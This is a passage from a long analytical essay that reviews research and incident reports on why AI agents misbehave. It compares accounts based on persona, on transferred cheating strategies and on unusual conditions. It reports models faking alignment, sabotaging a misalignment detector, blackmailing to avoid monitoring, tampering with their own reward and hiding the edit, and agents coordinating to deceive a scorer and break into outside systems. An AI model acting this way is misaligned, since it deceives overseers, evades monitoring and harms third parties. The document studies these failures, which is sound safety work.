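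In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Such features might only describe misconduct after it has appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this concern by extracting the relevant part of the model's activity before anyone has trained a misaligned version.

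Training can cause misconduct by damaging the model, and some critics suspect that this is the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, misaligned and incoherent answers increased together, and misalignment fell below 1% once they excluded versions of the model that were too incoherent. In their main experiments, though, they replaced incoherent answers with new samples and checked the worst-scoring answers by hand. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a much smaller model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. Damage therefore doesn't explain the main effect, although it may explain some weaker reports of it.

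The change was also easy to undo. The model trained on insecure code scored 0.1% on the misalignment test after 35 training steps on secure code, and 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. Such a quick reversal is more to be expected if fine-tuning had switched the model between characters it already knew than if the model had built up a new set of harmful skills.

### Anthropic's study of rewarded cheating

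Most of these models learned from deliberately bad answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what happens when a model learns to cheat on the kind of task that developers really use. They told a pretrained model how to exploit its coding tasks, using synthetic documents (invented articles made to resemble pretraining text) and hints in its instructions. They then trained it with RL in Anthropic's production coding environments, and it learned to cheat.

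The model also did things that nobody had trained it to do. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it made up a harmless answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

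None of this would help a program pass its tests. A weaker detector might help an agent keep cheating, but a plan to hack its developer's servers goes well beyond that.

Anthropic next tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's judgements of its answers. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

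*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises three other remedies that worked better: preventing the model from learning the hacks, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that an undesired behaviour is allowed there, so that learning it spreads less to other settings. The inoculated model still cheated, but showed much less of the other misconduct. Instructions that strictly forbade the hacks led to far more misalignment. Anthropic says it now uses inoculation when training its Claude models, as a backstop against hacks it fails to notice.

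This result favours the character view. The inoculated model learned to cheat and earned reward for it, much as the other model did, so a sentence of permission shouldn't matter much if only a useful strategy spread. But permission matters a great deal if the model learns what kind of agent cheats, because an obedient agent would also use a hack that its instructions allow. A model that cheats after a strict warning must be a more defiant character than one that cheats without a warning.

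A supporter of the transfer view can reply that the model may have learned to cheat only when its instructions mention permission, a cue that most tests leave out. Dubiński and colleagues found something like this in models fine-tuned on insecure code with an inoculating instruction. These models behaved well with no instruction, but misbehaved under some instructions that merely told them to be honest or truth-seeking. In a related test with GPT-4.1, training on the model's own answers, which is closer to RL, cut the misconduct that the original instruction set off from 21.6% to 11.6%. So inoculation may hide some misconduct as well as prevent some.

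### Replications and failures

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main finding outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, with RL on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. They included hints about two ways to cheat, ending the program before the tests ran and returning the expected answers directly.

The misalignment score, which ran from 0 to 1, was the average of ten measures. Eight came from an automated auditor that draws the model into varied scenarios. In the ninth, the model could use blackmail to stop people from installing a system to monitor it. In the tenth, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

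Misalignment rose only in runs that learned to cheat, and it rose as the cheating began. The five runs that cheated without inoculation ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated runs also cheated, but scored about the same as models that hadn't learned to.

Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents, which explained that reward hacking helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good behaviour. The model came to defend hacking, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. This is a problem for a simple version of the character view, because the model's stated opinion of cheating did not determine how learning to cheat affected it. Jose and Stastny think the documents changed what the model said but not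 a deeper link between cheating and other misconduct, which had formed in pretraining.

Another of their experiments provides some of the best support for the character view. They wrote about 19,000 documents that describe reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences. Training on the documents alone had little effect, and learning to cheat had no meaningful effect on the original model's ethical reasoning. But when the model was trained on the documents and then learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. An opinion about ethics doesn't help anyone pass a coding test, so learning to cheat made the model more consequentialist only because the model associated consequentialism with cheaters.

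Other attempts have found much less. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models hacked consistently but showed misalignment inconsistently, and mainly in the monitoring and framing scenarios. Inviting the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment, contrary to Anthropic's result. In a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much about inoculation.

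OpenAI's models also changed less when they learned real cheating than when they learned bad advice. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of an o3-mini model. One had trained with a weak grader and cheated on about 80% of its programming tasks, while the other had trained with a strict grader and almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the general misalignment test, but the cheating version bluffed more often, confidently answering questions that needed tools it didn't have. It was also more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of a target. A strategy of satisfying the grader by any available route would explain both habits at least as well as a bad character would.

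The documents and hints in Anthropic's study also complicate this view, because they could have given the model the idea that cheats are villains. According to Jose and Stastny, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that their documents left the model's alignment unchanged before RL only when at most 1% of the mixture described reward hacking. Jose and Stastny's first experiment used no such documents, so they aren't necessary for the effect. But it did use hints, and the work that relied on RL alone found only limited spread. It is still uncertain how much a model's character changes when it discovers a hack for itself.

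A model may also have been trained on research papers that predict that reward hackers will turn on their developers, and may simply act out the prediction. This explanation is closer to a version of the character view than an objection to it, because it traces the conduct to human text. If it is right, the effect could vary with what people have written, and could grow as they write more. But it can't be the whole explanation, because no paper had described emergent misalignment when the first models showed it, and the Hitler examples had nothing to do with AI.

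### Closeness to the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival account that does not involve characters. They argue that a fine-tuned model misbehaves on questions that resemble its training examples. They measured how close 822 questions from real conversations were to the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation, then fine-tuned the model and had another AI rate how evil its answers were.

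Fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to questions further from their training data. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect relationship, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Misalignment also fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict which questions it will later answer badly.

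Li and colleagues also tested whether models trained on different kinds of harmful data adopt the same evil persona. A version of the open model Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the pattern of activity linked to its own misalignment reduced this to 1.3%. When they instead removed the pattern taken from a version trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. If both versions had adopted the same persona, removing either pattern should have lowered the rate.

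For comparison, the researchers also instructed the original models to be evil. The correlation with distance was then inconsistent, ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona.

That conclusion is reasonable if a persona must appear everywhere. But similarity to the training data explains where a model misbehaves better than it explains what the model does there. Even if a question about dinner guests somehow resembles the insecure code a model was trained on, nothing in that code recommends inviting Nazis.

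Dubiński and colleagues propose "conditional personas", characters that appear only in response to certain cues. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answers as code. Anthropic's model, which was polite in conversation and hostile in programming work, also fits the description of a conditional persona.

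Character may also help determine how far a habit spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned to cheat while playing a role, such as a playful mentor or a competitor. Normally, much of the cheating stayed within the role. In some runs, the researchers first trained the model on ordinary web text to write in the role the same way it writes by default. The gap between cheating inside and outside the role then fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero for the mentor, and from 34.6 to 2 for the competitor. The model carried the cheating over when the role was close to its usual character. Li and colleagues could also describe this result in terms of distance, so it doesn't settle which view is right.

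How far a trained persona spreads is fairly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often five models showed a trained persona inside and outside the subject they were trained on. A formula fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth well for a flattering persona and moderately well for an unsafe one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes testing this by protecting that ability during fine-tuning and checking whether the misconduct still appears. Both studies, like Li and colleagues', concern fine-tuning, so their findings may not apply to RL on coding tasks.

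### Misconduct that gains nothing

The transfer view explains the spread of cheating differently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a shortcut that grows into a general way of pursuing "whatever the evaluator can be made to reward". An agent that has learned this should misbehave where there is an evaluator to satisfy or an obstacle to get around. If training has instead given the agent the character of a cheat, it should sometimes misbehave when it has nothing to gain.

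| Test after a model has learned to cheat | Transfer view | Character view |
|---|---|---|
| A checker that deception could fool | More deception | More deception |
| A user whom bad advice would harm, with no benefit to the model | No change | More bad advice |
| Documents that link cheats with an irrelevant trait | No change in the trait | The trait appears along with the cheating |
| The same hacks, but with permission during training | Similar spread | Less spread |

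Many published tests belong in the top row, where the two views can't be told apart. The trading assistant gains influence by framing a colleague, and blackmail keeps a monitor away, so a sufficiently broad strategy could produce both behaviors. On the second row, models fine-tuned on bad examples behave as the character view predicts, but OpenAI's reward-hacking models, which scored 0%, don't. The consequentialist experiment supports the character view on the third row. On the fourth, Anthropic's inoculation result supports it, but the UK institute's results don't.

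The July agents mostly used deception strategically. METR found that they spent days trying to trick the scorer and paid little attention to deceiving people, who, as far as the agents knew, played no part in the scoring. Even the lie about network diagnostics helped with the break-in. If the agents had been dishonest in general, they should have told more lies that served no purpose.

The agent that vetoed social engineering had helped to start the attack, so it set a limit that a stock villain wouldn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wondered whether its restraint was connected with the agents' focus on tricking an automated scorer instead of humans. Supporters of the character view can explain the veto by choosing a different character, since fiction has plenty of burglars who refuse to con anyone face to face. But if they choose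 the character after seeing the behaviour, the view explains as little as a loosely described strategy does.

The July record also offers little evidence about pointless misconduct, because the agents were working on hacking tasks and nobody asked them for medical advice or their opinion of humanity. OpenAI could run a better test on the saved versions of the internal model. It would ask an early and a late version ordinary questions on which harmful answers gain nothing, once as plain conversation and once formatted like coding tasks, in case the bad character appears only in that format. If the late version cheated more on coding tasks but answered these questions no worse, the reward for cheating would have taught it a strategy without changing its character much.

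## The view that unusual conditions explain the misconduct

A model can behave well in every test its developer thought of and still misbehave in a situation nobody tested. On the conditions view, the July misconduct happened in such a situation. OpenAI names three unusual circumstances: impossible tasks, persistence over very long runs, and messages from other agents that drew an agent away from its goals. It discusses the missing safeguards separately.

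### Difficulty, effort and company

OpenAI's best evidence is the difficulty of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Before the attack, none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks discussed were among those 198. Even if agents discussed all 198, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

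However, the "unsolved" tasks may not be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the named flaw is useless in 30 to 40% of the targets, which would make about 270 to 360 tasks impossible. Either that estimate is too high, or models had already obtained some of those tasks' flags by another route, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

Task difficulty alone wasn't enough to produce the misconduct. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents in total reached the board. Difficulty also wasn't strictly necessary, since Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that some agents on the board had tasks they could have solved.

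The size of an agent's reasoning budget helps to explain whether it used the board. OpenAI gave its agents a range of budgets, some far larger than its products allow, and the share of agents that used the board rose with the budget. OpenAI says that agents with extremely large budgets mainly drove the incident, and that some turned to riskier methods as they kept working.

Part of that rise could occur simply because longer runs give an agent more time to find the board. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding it in each hour of work, it has about a 10% chance of finding it within 10 hours and a 63% chance within 100 hours, without becoming any more willing to cheat. To show that long runs change how agents behave, OpenAI would have to compare the hourly rate early and late in the same runs. It has published only the rate for each level of effort.

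Other agents clearly influenced what happened on the board. One agent noted in its chain of thought, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Will Anderson argues that the group made its members' failings worse. But he adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the messages may mostly have given agents a justification for what they were doing anyway. The messages also can't explain the founder, which acted before other agents had joined it.

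Even under these conditions, a few agents refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. This supports the idea that the model's ordinary restraint had not disappeared.

But two of OpenAI's three circumstances came partly from training, because the company had trained the internal model to persist and to collaborate. A model without that training might have given up on the same impossible task after an hour, or ignored a stranger's note. The view is more convincing about the broken tasks and the missing safeguards, which had nothing to do with the model's habits.

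### What the production setup changes

OpenAI ran the July evaluations without most of the protections it gives its customers. It switched off the hacking filters, did not monitor the agents' chains of thought, and did not have a second model review risky actions. The agents had only a light, generic system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before its task. In its products, OpenAI uses the system prompt to tell agents to stay within bounds.

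After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model a production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI attributes this drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another.

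This is the strongest evidence for the conditions view, because the weights stay the same and only the surroundings change. If the result holds up, a developer can prevent most of this misconduct without retraining the model. But "can fall" may describe the best case, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, the number of runs, or the name of the model it tested. It had stopped running the internal model on July 25, so the result may come from a less persistent model.

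The result also doesn't show that the habit has gone. A model that attacks other systems under one prompt but not under another has learned something that the second prompt suppresses. The habit could return if a customer writes a different prompt, or if a task runs long enough for the instructions to lose their effect on the model.

OpenAI's other checks concern detection. It says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, and that its reviewing model would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. These are good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks on outsiders, but they provide little evidence about how often agents would attempt them.

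Testing without safeguards is also less unusual than the word "outlier" suggests. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the industry had done it for years. He thought the models' capabilities had changed. Tasks with no solution are common too. OpenAI admits that it can't keep them out of its training, and customers will give agents tasks with dead links and missing files every day.

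### Rare acts in a large number of runs

Even an agent that almost never misbehaves will do so somewhere if a developer runs enough copies. Suppose that the chance of an agent starting a message board is *p* in any one run, and that *n* runs are independent of each other. Then

P(at least one board) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 10,000 and *n* is 20,000, the chance that no agent starts a board is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 14%. The chance of at least one board is therefore about 86%, and the average number of boards is two.

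| Number of runs | Chance of a board if *p* is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a board if *p* is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 2% |
| 2,000,000 | almost 100% | 86% |

A board appearing among tens of thousands of agents is very weak evidence of what a typical agent would do. A researcher who ran the same model 1,000 times would probably see no board and might call its behaviour excellent. METR knew of two boards that agents started on July 8, which would fit a rate of around one in 10,000. The number of agents willing to start a board was probably higher, because an agent that found an existing board had no need to start another.

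Many more agents joined in than started a board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 or so attackers were at most 3.5% of them, but most agents never came across the board and so never faced the choice. Of the agents that had already spent hours on the board, more than 90% took part. The calculation explains how a board could appear even if hardly any agent would start one, but not why so many of the agents already there went along with a break-in.

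The danger remains for the same reason. One founder was enough to give 1,200 agents a way to share what they found. Reducing the rate by a factor of 100 helps a great deal, but a developer that then runs 100 times as many agents can expect as many cases as before, as the bottom row of the table shows. Companies that sell agents to the public may reach that scale quickly.

The formula treats runs as independent, but copies of one model tend to act alike. If the 20,000 runs came in batches of 100 that always did the same thing, there would be only 200 independent trials. The chance that any board appears would fall from 86% to 2%, but if one did, 100 agents would start it together. Ordinary testing is more likely to miss these rarer, larger incidents.

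Anderson similarly argues that misconduct tied to a particular context can be dangerous. Many agents in a company may share one code repository or website, and anything there that sets off one of them could set off the rest. People who worry about AI takeover have mostly imagined an agent that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. A developer that argues its models are safe because they have no consistent hidden goals would miss the risk from shared contexts.

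### Newport's objection to "civilisations"

Some people think the conditions were even more ordinary, and that dramatic language has hidden this. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to a Dwarkesh Podcast summary that referred to "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. He explains that an agent is a fairly simple program that runs in a loop. It prompts a language model for the next step, carries out that step and adds the result to the next prompt. After thousands of unsupervised rounds, he says, the goal is almost certain to come out garbled, as in a game of telephone.

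At first, Newport also explained the "swarm" as something mundane, mostly a way of managing prompts. Long requests confuse a language model, so a main loop often hands a step to a secondary loop that starts with a short, clean request.

He corrected that account on September 1, 2026, after readers objected and he looked more closely at METR's report. He wrote that his description fitted ordinary coding products, but that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, each starting few or no others. He added that the model was reportedly tuned for cooperation, which might have made the messages "somewhat expected".

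The correction removes the most reassuring part of his explanation. No main program had divided the July work among helpers, so the agents' organisation must have had another cause. Cooperation learned in training is a good candidate, which would suggest that the organisation came from what OpenAI had rewarded rather than from the circumstances.

His objection to the word "civilisation" still holds after the correction. The agents had finite budgets, most of them shared a narrow purpose, and the board lasted less than a week before many of its members stopped at once. The word suggests a lasting society and does not help explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

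Newport also warns against trusting the chains of thought. He cites research in which models gave plausible reasons unrelated to how they had reached their answers, and other research in which models that had been told they were AI systems tended to write like characters in science fiction. His warning is fair when applied to the agents' talk of "sacrifice" and "the collective". It matters less for the main findings, because the agents' actions matched their stated aims. They said they wanted to fool a scorer, and they built easier targets and altered command outputs.

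A garbled goal does not explain the same actions well. Some agents did drift from their tasks, but after days of work many were still trying to get a passing score from the scorer they imagined. A reader replied to Newport that describing agents as having beliefs and goals is useful when it yields predictions. The reader's example was that the agents would have skipped much of this work if they had not expected a check on their methods.

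### Whether the hacking subject was to blame

ExploitGym's tasks involve breaking into software, and Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Cotra that this subject might have made the agents more inclined to break rules. He said all the agents had the same kind of prompt about hacking, which may have led every copy towards bad behaviour at once.

Cotra replied that the investigators had found no particular evidence that the tasks' subject made the crimes more likely, and that the impossibility of the tasks had much more clearly contributed. As a counterexample, she described a biology task in which an agent lacked something it needed and also broke out of its containment and cheated. This appears to be the case of the missing protein file in May, though OpenAI's account of it is milder. Even by that account, the agent acted without authorisation in a task unrelated to hacking, as agents also did in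 OpenAI's training runs in the cases of the spreadsheet task and the social media post.

She acknowledged that the subject may have mattered in a more practical way. The agents had to attack real software that people discuss online, so they had reason to look for clues on the internet. That led them to examine Artifactory, where they found the board. Agents with a different kind of impossible task might have cheated in some other way and never met.

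The investigators couldn't test any of this, because OpenAI had shut down the internal model. Cotra said that a test would require rerunning the whole setup with other impossible tasks. A full test would need four groups of agents, one each for solvable and unsolvable tasks in hacking and in another field, such as biology. If break-outs were common in both unsolvable groups and rare in both solvable ones, impossibility would be the main condition. If they were common only in the hacking groups, Patel's suggestion would be right.

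Such a rerun would still leave the model's training unchanged. The Decoder reports that METR also wants experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure the effect on behaviour. Only both kinds of experiment together could show whether impossible tasks lead any capable model to misbehave, or mainly models that training has prepared to do so.

Patel himself didn't find the hacking explanation comforting. He said that if only 1% of a company's agents work on security and only those misbehave, they could still compromise its training systems.

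### Evidence from other models

Models other than the internal model also cheat on impossible tasks. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Leading models of the time cheated often, but stricter instructions, hidden tests or a way to report the problem could greatly reduce cheating. This supports the conditions view in one respect, since small changes in the setup had large effects. But it also shows that an agent can start cheating without being in a swarm or running for a week.

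The models in *ImpossibleBench* were mostly commercial products whose developers haven't published what training rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues' experiment with contradictory tests partly fills that gap. On one set of such tasks, their small model cheated far more often after training that rewarded hacking than before it. The tasks were equally impossible both times, so most of the cheating depended on what training had rewarded.

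ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Anthropic and Meta said after the July attack that their AI systems had gone rogue too. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models broke into real organisations during evaluations that the company had set up wrongly, so faulty tests are again part of the explanation. But when several companies have such accidents within months, the conditions look more like a normal hazard of testing capable agents than a freak event. The disclosures don't give a rate, because companies report incidents but not the runs in which nothing happened.

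The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour from Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, the model tried to carry out a real attack through shared software during a cybersecurity test, and pressured the volunteer who maintained that software. Its agents also coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers the case less serious than OpenAI's. He thinks Anthropic, like OpenAI, probably trains its agents to work under a coordinating agent, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this or knows whether training rewarded unauthorised messages.

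Conflict between agents can produce serious misconduct in ordinary work. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents sharing one codebase were told to convert it to different programming languages. They often tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware. The individual assignments were routine, so the conflict between them must have been a major cause of the misconduct.

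More is known about the training in another of Anderson's examples. In a test where agents run competing businesses, Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed training on business tasks and training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared, so the competitive test was evidently not enough to make the model lie. It's unclear whether the removed training had rewarded lying itself or only toughness that led to lying in the test. The second possibility would be a case of transfer.

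The institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that such acts are rare. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters off, completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attacks, which were all simulated. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. Even Sol's rate, about one run in 16, is far higher than one in 10,000, though the institute may have chosen scenarios that make such attacks more likely.

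Conditions that are the same for both models can't explain the gap between them. Astra may be more capable, so that it completes attacks that Sol attempts but fails. Its training may also have rewarded more persistence or probing. The completion rates are consistent with either explanation, and OpenAI has not published enough detail about what Astra's training rewarded to settle the question.

OpenAI later dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In August, OpenAI had said it was developing training to keep agents within their task and permissions. Nothing public shows what the new model's training had rewarded, or whether its tests involved impossible tasks and very long runs. If the model also left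 its scope on short tasks it could solve honestly, the conditions OpenAI named for the July misconduct would not explain that behaviour.

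## Controlled experiments on how far learned cheating spreads

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose what training rewards, so they don't have to reconstruct it after an incident. They can then look for misconduct that training never rewarded. These experiments have found that learned cheating can spread to new tasks, but the rates range from one trial in several hundred to about two in five, and some models have shown almost none.

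### What a clean test needs

To test whether rewarding an agent for copying test answers makes it more likely to read private files, researchers need a complete record of what training rewarded. The training tasks must also contain no private files, since otherwise the agent might have opened one by chance and scored well.

These experiments also need a baseline, a copy of the model that hasn't had the training being tested. Ideally, the copy has had the same amount of RL, but on tasks that reward only honest work.

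Detecting rare acts requires many trials. If researchers see no cases in *n* trials, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

### Game-playing agents with the wrong goal

The earliest experiments used agents that played simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that kept their abilities in a new setting but used them for a goal their designers hadn't intended. In CoinRun, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

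In a later version of this experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, its result would look like partial success.

Another game from Langosco and colleagues is closer to the July attack. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Training had never rewarded it for collecting keys, but doing so had always helped it earn reward. The July agents' efforts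 to get better internet access in case it proved useful may have a similar origin.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same pattern with shields. Their agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never earned it points.

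More varied training largely fixed both problems. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. A developer may therefore need only a few examples in which a habit that usually achieves the intended goal fails to do so, but has to know which habit to look for.

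It can be hard to guess from the rewards what an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. The training rewards had been equally consistent with "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing", and only the new test showed that the second description fitted the agent better.

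The CoinRun and maze agents learned from images and rewards without reading any human text, so they can't have been imitating a character from a story. They are therefore good evidence that reward alone can produce the kind of transfer that the transfer view describes. The games show that agents can keep a habit after it stops being useful. But nobody had forbidden these agents to collect keys or run past a coin, so the games don't test whether an agent will keep a habit when a rule forbids it.

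### Anthropic's curriculum from flattery to tampering

In 2024, a team led by Carson Denison at Anthropic tested whether mild cheating could lead to serious cheating in a language model. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a curriculum, a series of training tasks that each offered a more serious way to cheat:

1. In the earliest stage, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views.
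2. In a later one, it could earn reward by changing a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete.
3. At the end, the researchers gave the model a version of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward. They never trained it in this setting and only watched what it did.

Models that had learned to cheat at one stage began cheating at the next before they had trained on it. For example, models that had learned to flatter began to falsify checklists. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview with one of the researchers, the host Daniel Filan recalled that the rate of false checklists had risen from zero to forty-something percent, and Hubinger thought that was about right.

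The final step was much rarer. Models that had been through the curriculum edited their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in seven of those they also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below 0.003%. The curriculum therefore raised the rate by a factor of at least about 45. If the team had run only 1,000 trials, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing no tampering.

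The team then took models that had finished the curriculum and trained them not to flatter. Tampering fell substantially, by about half as Filan and Hubinger remembered it, but stayed above the baseline. The transfer view predicts this partial reduction. General training to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference to tampering.

Critics questioned whether the final task was a fair test. According to AXRP, the researchers asked the model how many rounds of training there had been, but none of its files contained the answer. One file held a reward function that always returned −10, and another checked that it did. The task was impossible and the code was odd, so an edit might have been a clumsy attempt to be useful.

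Hubinger replied that the Claude 2 models of the time were poor at exploring files, and that a less obvious answer pushed them to look around. He added that the team had decided not to adjust the task after seeing results, to avoid tuning the experiment until it gave the result they wanted. His point about tuning is good, but it doesn't explain why the task had to be impossible.

The baseline is a better defence, because the helpful model faced the same impossible task and never tampered with the reward, so impossibility alone didn't cause the tampering. But the team didn't test the trained models on a version they could solve, so the tampering may have required both the curriculum and the impossible task. The result is therefore also compatible with the conditions view.

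The models' reasoning was mixed too. Hubinger said that models sometimes explicitly planned to get the highest possible reward and sometimes persuaded themselves that the reward function looked unfinished and needed work. Both led to the same edit, but only the first clearly shows a cheating strategy.

The setting was also artificial, since Anthropic told the models that they were in training and gave them a private space to reason in. Anthropic made no claim about how commercial models would behave. Hubinger said he had expected more spread than the team found, so he took the results as slightly reassuring.

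### Cheating carried from one task to another

Later studies looked for less dramatic acts, which makes the effect easier to measure. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on written demonstrations of harmless cheating. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the models then cheated in new ways in new environments, and in some cases misbehaved more broadly.

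Most of the demonstrations showed cheating on purpose, and the models learned by imitating them, so the results are evidence about imitation more than about reward. The format of the demonstrations alone does not explain the misconduct, though. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* and report that closely matched examples without the cheating did not produce broad misconduct.

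A team at IBM Research used RL and built four environments, each with a different loophole:

- A model received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. It learned to behave well when the style suggested a test and badly otherwise.
- A model graded its own answers. When audits were rare, it learned to claim that it was always right.
- A model wrote summaries for a score based on overlapping words. It raised the score with summaries that were less useful to a reader.
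- A model submitted code in a form that also contained a field for its score. It learned to change the score.

The team then found that a model that had learned one exploit would generally use another, and would also discover another more quickly. A "student" model trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more.

Only the immediate use of another exploit is direct evidence about misconduct that training never rewarded, because a model that learns the next exploit faster still has to be rewarded for it. Faster learning still matters in practice, because if a developer leaves one loophole open, the model may need less time to learn to exploit the next. IBM's account gives no rates, so it doesn't show how strong either effect is.

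Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, do give rates. They built a puzzle in which a model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, and they could identify every hack exactly. The model can edit both its answer file and the file containing the test. Training rewards anything that passes the test, while a separate check that doesn't affect training shows whether the arithmetic is right.

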